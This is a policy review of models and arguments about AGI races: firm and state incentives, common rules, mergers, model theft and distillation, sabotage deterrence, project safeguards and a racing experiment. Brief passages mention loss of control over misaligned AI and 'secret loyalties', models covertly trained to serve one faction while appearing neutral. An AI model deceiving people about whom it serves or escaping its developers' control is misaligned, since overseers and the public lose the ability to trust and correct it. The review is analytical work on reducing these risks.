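*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects risk. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

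*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that making a catastrophe worse would not persuade firms to wait if it would be equally bad for the firm that moves first and the firm that moves second. In standard investment theory, firms wait when a mistake would be very costly. But a catastrophe that reduces the value of both positions by the same amount does not affect the choice between them. This holds only if the danger is about the same whoever goes first. A firm whose own work adds noticeably to the danger still has some reason to slow down.

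In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more chips always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed, which is a reason for caution about restricting chips in an industry that already has few leading firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This resembles Belfield's partnership, which would get priority for the newest chips.

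The model also gives some support to a joint laboratory without a ban. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Ho and colleagues had speculated that a neutral coalition might have a similar effect. The effect presumably depends on the public project having a real chance of winning, because private firms have little reason to adjust to a competitor they expect to beat easily.

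A country's incentive to race depends heavily on how badly the loser does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or observe a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If a country races and wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. When *W* is 0.1 and the rival has stopped, a country that also stops gets at least 0.9. Racing and winning has an expected payoff of only 0.85, so the country has no reason to race. If *W* is close to 1, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, and a country that could gain a large advantage by racing would do so. Leaders who think the winner takes everything are therefore much harder to bring into an agreement, even if they accept the same estimate of the danger.

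### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories in one country and assigns dates and probabilities to it. Each laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent and lets the laboratories choose how to split the rest. Their computing power doubles every six months regardless of the split.

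The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Let *x* be the percentage of its computing power that a laboratory gives to capability research, and *T* the length of the period in months. With Gan's baseline numbers, his arrival formula becomes

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

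The 50 and the 18 come from the reference case, in which a laboratory gives 50 per cent of its computing power to research and takes 18 months. The equation uses a square root because quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the laboratory halves its research share to 25 per cent, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586. Two raised to the power 1.842 is 3.586, so the laboratory takes 12 times 1.842, or 22.1, months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

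Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already. In the reference case, half of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and half from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the 5 per cent share cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay gives researchers more time to learn about safety, but it also adds months of exposure to models already in use. If researchers learned nothing about safety during the delay, slowing down would increase the risk, so neither a racing laboratory nor laboratories under a common rule would slow down.

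A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business worth a fixed amount, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. A laboratory that arrives one year before two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by enough. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' combined value would require a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which just compensates for receiving their profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as much. It ignores the other two laboratories' losses from a catastrophe, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this triples the requirement to 0.75 per cent. Delay would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which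 adds another 7.5 per cent.

The common rule in this model maximises the laboratories' own gains and gives no weight to anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A rule that took harm to those people into account could require still more caution.

### How much a common rule changes

Gan's main results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
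|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing laboratories are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 per cent research share. He then adjusted the value of a head start until racing laboratories would choose that share. The calculation estimates how much a common rule would help if AI companies raced this hard and racing were this dangerous, but it cannot show that either is true.

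Many experts would start from a lower risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than estimates that do. He repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent risk from racing, and the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the baseline. A racing laboratory then requires about seven times as much benefit from a month of delay as the common rule does, instead of 33 times. The model cannot reproduce the assumed 50 per cent research share if the risk from racing is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

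The common rule would also nearly halt capability research during its 69 months. Giving that research 0.06 per cent of computing power is enough only because the total grows almost 3,000-fold, so that this share eventually exceeds everything the laboratory owned at the start. It is hard to imagine companies buying so many chips for nearly six years while keeping almost all of them away from research. The version with at most a year's delay seems a better guide to what governments might agree to, and it still reduces the risk substantially, from 75 to 47 per cent.

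The shares of the racing that Gan attributes to the prize and to the externality depend on which he removes first. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39 per cent if he has already removed the externality. The two reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the damage gives more weight to every advantage of speed. The contest's average share is 65 per cent in the baseline and 44 per cent in the case with a 25 per cent risk. An agreement to divide the winner's profits equally would remove the contest, so it might slow a race considerably without any limit on research, though it would do less if the danger were smaller.

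### Restraint, audits and open publication

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals might slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. His baseline lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small cut in research by one laboratory has no effect on the others. If one laboratory cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only about a quarter of the reduction when the same limit binds everyone.

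Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but racing laboratories undo part of the gain by doing more capability research. If each must put a quarter of its computing power into safety, they raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent, and the risk falls to 53.6 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety requirement, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Gan's model probably exaggerates how far real companies would go. Its laboratories can leave no computing power for customers because they have no revenue to lose during the takeoff period, whereas real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips.

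Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because each signatory would gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. They might also make safety research more productive, but the laboratories would then speed up, which would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

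Open publication does much better. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so research no longer improves anyone's chance at the prize. Each laboratory's research moves the whole industry forward, and the laboratory gets only its own share of both the earlier profits and the added danger. It then weighs danger against delay as it would under a common rule, and the industry slows to the same pace.

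Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this, but teams in their model learn who is ahead and keep their advantages, while laboratories in Gan's model give their advantages away.

Actual publication would fall short of this ideal. A three-month delay would leave some of the contest in place, because a three-month head start still multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.25 at Gan's baseline setting. Companies might also keep their best work private, and published findings would reach competitors abroad, who are not in the model. Gan interprets catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so he does not count the danger of criminals or hostile states using the published work. These omissions are serious for an international project, because open publication might slow a race between companies while arming people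 outside it.

### When rivals can restrain themselves

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. If they could watch one another and respond, each might hold back for fear of starting a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled this possibility with two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle.

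Whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with the profits from going faster. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed. Let a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it races, and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, they go half a unit faster and their profits grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If only one firm's choice changes, that firm gains ½ × 2 = 1. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two numbers divide the possibilities into three:

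| Effective rate of disaster in an all-out race | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, the extra profits are worth the danger even when both firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off pacing, but each would still race against a rival that raced. The outcome then depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and an agreement could help by assuring each that the other would hold back. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not, so racing cannot continue forever. These results apply when safety knowledge is level with the firms at the start. If it has fallen far behind, the leader may race forever, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much.

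In the Fudenberg and Koh model, firms restrain themselves only when the danger is large. They may still accept a moderate danger that outsiders would find unacceptable. Faster safety research encourages restraint by lowering both thresholds. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because keeping pace with it requires the firms to give up much less speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes racing laboratories go faster. The two results are compatible because Gan's firms respond to a lower risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's respond to a smaller sacrifice of speed.

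Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival learns about a new model only when the company deploys it, some time after building it. During that delay, a company can race while appearing to keep its promise. The rival may race once it finds out, but by then the company that broke its promise has a lead it can keep. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough.

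Under their formula, with the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster of 0.9, the longest interval that permits restraint is 0.61 of the model's units of time. If the rate of disaster falls to 0.6, the longest interval is 0.09. A danger one-third smaller therefore requires companies to detect cheating about seven times as fast, though the model's units do not correspond to months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the interval. A common rule would require the same access.

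In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot return to the race. They find that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, two competitors advance at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a definite limit. In several versions of the model, this limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point, so competition with complete transparency might be almost as cautious as a monopoly. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, however, both may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other noticing in time that it has stopped.

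The outcome depends on trust as well as observation if each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels, they may either race or stop immediately. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that this problem disappears once detection is fast enough.

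### Merging the laboratories

A merger and a common rule have almost the same effect in Gan's model. A single owner of all three laboratories would take every laboratory's losses into account and have no rival to beat to the prize, so it would choose the same pace as the common rule. A merger could reduce risk slightly further if each separate frontier brings its own danger, since there would be one source of catastrophe instead of three. On that assumption, Gan's equations imply a risk of about 4 per cent for a sole laboratory, compared with 6 per cent for three laboratories under a common rule. Nearly all the benefit comes from ending the race, which governments could in principle do without founding a joint laboratory.

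A merger may be easier to supervise than separate companies under a common rule, because each company would still gain by cheating. If all the staff and chips belong to one project, inspectors mainly need to look for secret laboratories outside it, though governments would have to do that under either arrangement. Pooled computing power could make a joint project faster. Gan holds each laboratory's resources constant, so he does not show whether a merged project would use the additional chips for safety or for speed.

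The models also cover very little of how a merged project might fail. Gan considers one kind of incompetence, which is less productive safety research. If that research were only three-quarters as productive as he assumes, the risk under a common rule would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent, a small increase compared with the effect of racing. But he assumes that whoever sets the pace responds sensibly to the danger. A real project might misjudge it, or hurry because a member government wanted a military advantage or had an election coming. With no competing laboratory, fewer outsiders would have the equipment and experience to notice the mistake.

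These models also leave out the harm that a successful project could do on purpose. If a government used a perfectly controlled AI against its opponents or neighbours, Armstrong and colleagues would count the result as a success, and Gan's 6 per cent would not include it. These estimates therefore cover only half of the comparison for someone who fears a monopoly on AI as much as an accident.

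## Arguments about power, theft and the reactions of rivals

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. Its main concern is that the few people who control AI could deliberately abuse it. Forethought thinks the overall effect of centralisation is very unclear, but its best guess is that centralisation would be bad on balance because it concentrates power.

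### How a sole developer gains power

Engineers at a rival company can often tell whether a model favours its owner, and they have a commercial reason to say so. After a merger, few outsiders would have the skill or the motive to expose such bias. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve everyone.

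Competition also forces companies to sell access to their best models, because a company that withholds its best model loses customers to one that doesn't. A sole developer could keep its best model for itself and leave everyone else with a weaker one. This would be a nuisance with today's chatbots, but if the model could do most of the world's research and planning, withholding it would make the developer far more capable than everyone else.

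A sole developer would probably be closer to the government too. Forethought points out that there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely the government can work with each. A single project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the officials who should supervise it might come to depend on it. Forethought thinks all of this raises the risk that a small group could seize permanent control.

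The argument assumes that competition spreads power reasonably widely, which some critics of the companies would deny. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because their individual decisions could also eventually harm millions of people. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a technology to "oligarchs" and wants the state to take over. Three leading companies are not many, but nationalisation would give control of AI to a government that already commands an army and a nuclear arsenal. A company's chief executive has neither and can lose customers to a competitor.

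Centralising would also matter less if one company were going to pull far ahead anyway, perhaps because its AI had begun to improve itself. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms).

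The argument also assumes that people stay in control of the AI. If they lose control, it matters much less who owned the project. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Someone who accepts the 75 per cent chance in Gan's baseline might tolerate a considerable risk of tyranny to reduce it, but Gan's common rule achieves most of that reduction without a sole owner.

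This argument applies most strongly to a national project. An allied project would depend less on one government, but it would face just as little competition, and a dissatisfied customer in one member country could not switch to a developer in another. Under a global monopoly, nobody outside the project would have a comparable model.

### Remedies for concentrated power

The project could license its model to many companies, which would train it further for their customers and compete to sell access. In a stricter version, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies. This would restore competition in selling AI, though every seller would still depend on the same supplier.

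Forethought also suggests that the law could require the project to disclose its models' capabilities and its risk analyses, and could bar it from making money, advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

The weakness of these measures is that they all depend on policy. A company with rivals has to sell its model to stay in business, whereas a sole project sells because the government tells it to, and the government can change its mind. Forethought asked what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had become very powerful, and had seen no plan robust enough to do so.

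MacAskill's later design would let partner countries block major decisions and would divide the weights among them if possible. These protections are stronger than a domestic rule because they depend on people outside the government that might abuse the project. But they protect governments better than they protect citizens. If every member's leaders wanted AI for surveillance at home, none would have a reason to object. A global project would have more potential objectors, but that would not help much where governments share an interest against their own populations.

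### Theft of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for the training. Security specialists grade developers' security from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at levels 2 to 3, and doubted that a few months of quick fixes could get them to 4 or 5. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, gave a similar estimate and said that perhaps some of the most advanced companies were starting on level 4.

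A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and better access to government expertise. But its model would be more valuable to steal, so attackers would try harder and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. Merging projects would not reduce the number of employees and buildings exposed to attack unless the projects' total size also shrank. Forethought notes that a single project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to break into.

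Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights to a particular attacker in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Merging the companies into a single project with the same defences would reduce that risk even if stronger attacks doubled the attacker's chance of success to 20 per cent, but not if they tripled it to 30. Assuming independence favours the merger, because a method that works against one company may work against all three, which would make the chance of at least one theft lower than 27 per cent. The thief would probably also get a better model from the merged project.

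Whether theft is a good reason to centralise therefore depends mainly on whether the government could protect several projects well enough. Forethought thinks the government could provide the security itself or require companies to buy it, but concedes that its authors are not experts. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff checks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for purpose-built sites where some connections carry data in only one direction. Several companies could use the same design. But secure buildings and hardware take years to plan, and suitable specialists are presumably scarce, so a government in a hurry might be able to protect one project but not five.

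Even a well-defended project might not stop China from stealing its models, since China has more resources than most attackers and would have the strongest reason to try. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves, such as criminals who might use a stolen model for an attack.

Research insights are also worth stealing, and according to another RAND report, they are harder to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed. Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, in which a developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens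 (short pieces of text) across millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

A sole project with few customers would be less exposed to distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its model's answers. But the most promising way to limit the project's power is to let many companies sell access to its model, which would give foreign developers more places to query it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model. The project would have to choose how much secrecy to give up for wider access.

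An allied project would have more sites and staff, spread across more legal systems, and any member could be the weak point in its security. In a global project, China would be a part-owner and so have less reason to steal the model, but both China and the United States might still want a complete private copy.

### A larger lead

MacAskill wants his project to have a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Pooling the companies' chips might help build such a lead.

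This works only if the lead grows, and Forethought lists several reasons it might not. China could merge its own companies, and might do so faster than the US. It could blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. The American project could become bureaucratic, or miss good ideas because fewer teams were competing to find them. However, the lead could grow considerably if China doesn't have enough chips to respond, which Forethought gives as one way its conclusion could be wrong.

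The project's leaders would also have to use the lead for safety. A government that founded the project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop just before winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the Trump administration has declared its aim of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also think an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. These objections are more damaging than the doubts about the size of the lead, because even a very large lead does not improve safety if nobody is willing to use it for that purpose.

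China's reaction is hard to predict because nobody has tried such a merger. Martindale reports that in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China was responding to much less than a national AGI project, though warnings are easy to make. An allied project would probably provoke a stronger reaction than an American one because it could combine more chips with control of the machines that make them. A global project that included China would not need a lead over it.

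### Sabotage

China might also attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a country that sees a rival trying to be the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to impose its will on other countries. Either outcome threatens the first country's survival, so it has a strong reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds.

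Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a country to begin by spying. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a training run, and after that openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be close to the last resort. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers could still get in.

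*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an American "Manhattan Project" for AI would invite sabotage by rivals. Satellites could easily find such a facility, and a large fraction of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals. The paper would prefer countries to deter one another from bids for dominance, and it suggests ways to prevent accidental escalation. Governments could say in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack a site that only serves ordinary customers.

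According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A single large project might satisfy these conditions better than many companies, since it is easier to find and disable. The same paper cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that countries do attack dangerous projects, but none of the targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's.

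Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, especially if its leaders regarded superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security could make hacking and covert sabotage ineffective. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, and a government might launch one because it wrongly believed a data centre was training a dangerous model. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, since improved algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to pass today's frontier without large data centres.

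Covert sabotage therefore seems quite likely, and a stable standoff much less likely. The argument also applies to an allied project. Its members would offer more targets and might treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The argument could also apply to a private company that came close to superintelligence, because the prospect of dominance provokes the attack. A global project would remove most of the motive for sabotage, as long as the United States and China both belonged to it and neither suspected the other of running a secret copy.

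### The case for and against racing

Supporters of racing think a country should develop AGI as fast as possible so that no rival gets it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), national security depends on who gets that advantage, and another country is racing or will race.

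They represent the choice with a table of payoffs, which they revise as their argument proceeds. The last column below adds a calculation based on their payoffs. It assumes that the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing if your country races, and shows how low that chance would have to be if your country held back for holding back to be the better choice.

| Payoffs to your country | Neither races | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race | Rival's chance of racing must fall below |
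|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| According to supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 27% |
| With greater danger from a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 57% |
| With less benefit from winning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, for example, racing has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back gives 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is better only if the rival holds back more than 40 per cent of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so these percentages are illustrative. But the table does show that their case depends on restraint making the rival's restraint a good deal more likely. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing is never worse than holding back, even in the last row, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

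Some people argue that a race to develop frontier models would be dangerous. Aligning AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent the owner from misusing it, a rival from starting a preventive war, or people from gradually handing over too many decisions to machines. Laws and treaties might help with these problems, but they take time, and a race leaves less of it. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because there is little point in discovering that a model is dangerous if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

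A small lead in AI may not be decisive, which reduces the expected benefit of winning the race. The leading country might be able to use AI to dominate a rival whose models are many generations older, but not one that is only a single generation behind. The country in second place could also close the gap by theft or sabotage.

Supporters of racing reply that slower development could also slow safety work, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may need their help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that faster safety research does not help with problems that require political agreement. Supporters also argue that AI might improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but argue that such rapid progress would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

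The best reply is that the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country cannot realistically be certain of this, and they do not say what it should do if it were. In 2025 they cited as evidence that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States had loosened its controls on some advanced chips, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. China could have a secret programme, but if it does not, a national project founded on that suspicion might give it a reason to start one.

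The arguments against racing therefore also apply to a national or allied project that aims to win, but not to one that is willing to go slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties, which would not require a joint laboratory. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if governments could not agree on anything more ambitious.

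### Managing a single project

If one of several companies chooses a poor research method, another can try something better, but a sole project has no competitor to do this. This is a good argument against a monopoly when someone else can correct the mistake. It is weaker when the mistake causes a global catastrophe, because a careful competitor could not undo the damage and each additional project adds another chance of making the mistake.

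Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts about how an American government project could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Several of her proposals are meant to get bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 for sending urgent intelligence. In its first year it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal procedure to resolve the dispute, through a representative who would keep them anonymous.

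Other proposals would let people stop the work. Both engineers and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe before moving to each new stage. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what AI systems may do. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The project would also plan for stolen weights, military threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power, and it would develop ways to verify a future international agreement.

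Most of these measures would also work in a private company if a regulator required them. A single project that adopted them could be safer than a badly run one, but they are not a strong reason to merge the companies. The main advantage of a sole national project is that it could pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to remain willing to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests it cannot be done safely. Her safeguards depend heavily on that willingness, because a president determined to beat China could put great pressure on the board.

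An allied or global project could give each partner a seat on the board and its own copy of every emergency report, which would make it harder for one government to suppress a warning. But if any partner could order a pause, it might use that power to win concessions on trade or defence.

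## Experiments, exercises and surveys

Many arguments against a race assume that developers take less care when a rival is ahead or careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behaviour by paying members of the public to race each other in a simple online game.

### A race for money

The players came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Of the 471 who signed up, 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland.

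The instructions told each player to act for a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, the two players in a pair chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each could see the other's past choices and position. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize.

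Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied a race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it; losers kept their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

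Suppose a game in the 60 per cent group lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and earn 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points, because the chance of a setback is less than 7 per cent. But if both choose Unsafe every time, they tie again and can expect only 27 points each, less than half of what they would earn by always choosing Safe.

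### What the players did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that a maximum risk of 90 per cent would make people more careful than one of 60 per cent, but it made no difference. They also measured each player's general appetite for risk with a choice of gambles, and this did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

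The difference between 64 and 56 per cent is not very reliable either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group months later, after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

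Players paid more attention to their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The size of this effect is uncertain because a reckless player may provoke the rival into recklessness, so the rival's last move may partly reflect the player's own habits. Another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, found a much smaller effect that was just short of statistical significance.

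The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the effect of position depended on what happened in the previous round. The table shows the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player was behind, calculated from the coefficients in the most detailed analysis.

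| Previous round | Change in odds per step behind |
|---|---:|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| You chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| You chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Being behind seems to have made careful players less careful, but it had no such effect on players who were already choosing Unsafe. Even the effect on careful players is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han decided to study position and the rival's moves after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm both effects.

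Older research gives the idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments on other kinds of contest, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. They consider the direct evidence on technological races limited. The closest precedent they mention is a patent-race experiment that Zizzo published in 2002.

The game also differs from AI development in who suffers when something goes wrong. A player who lost the race was safe, but a company that lost might not be, so real developers have less reason to hold back than these players did. On the other hand, people might be more careful when millions of lives are at stake than when they could only lose £2.

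### A model of how strategies spread

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the game. It simulates a population of 100 players who tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally switch at random. Each player follows one of four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

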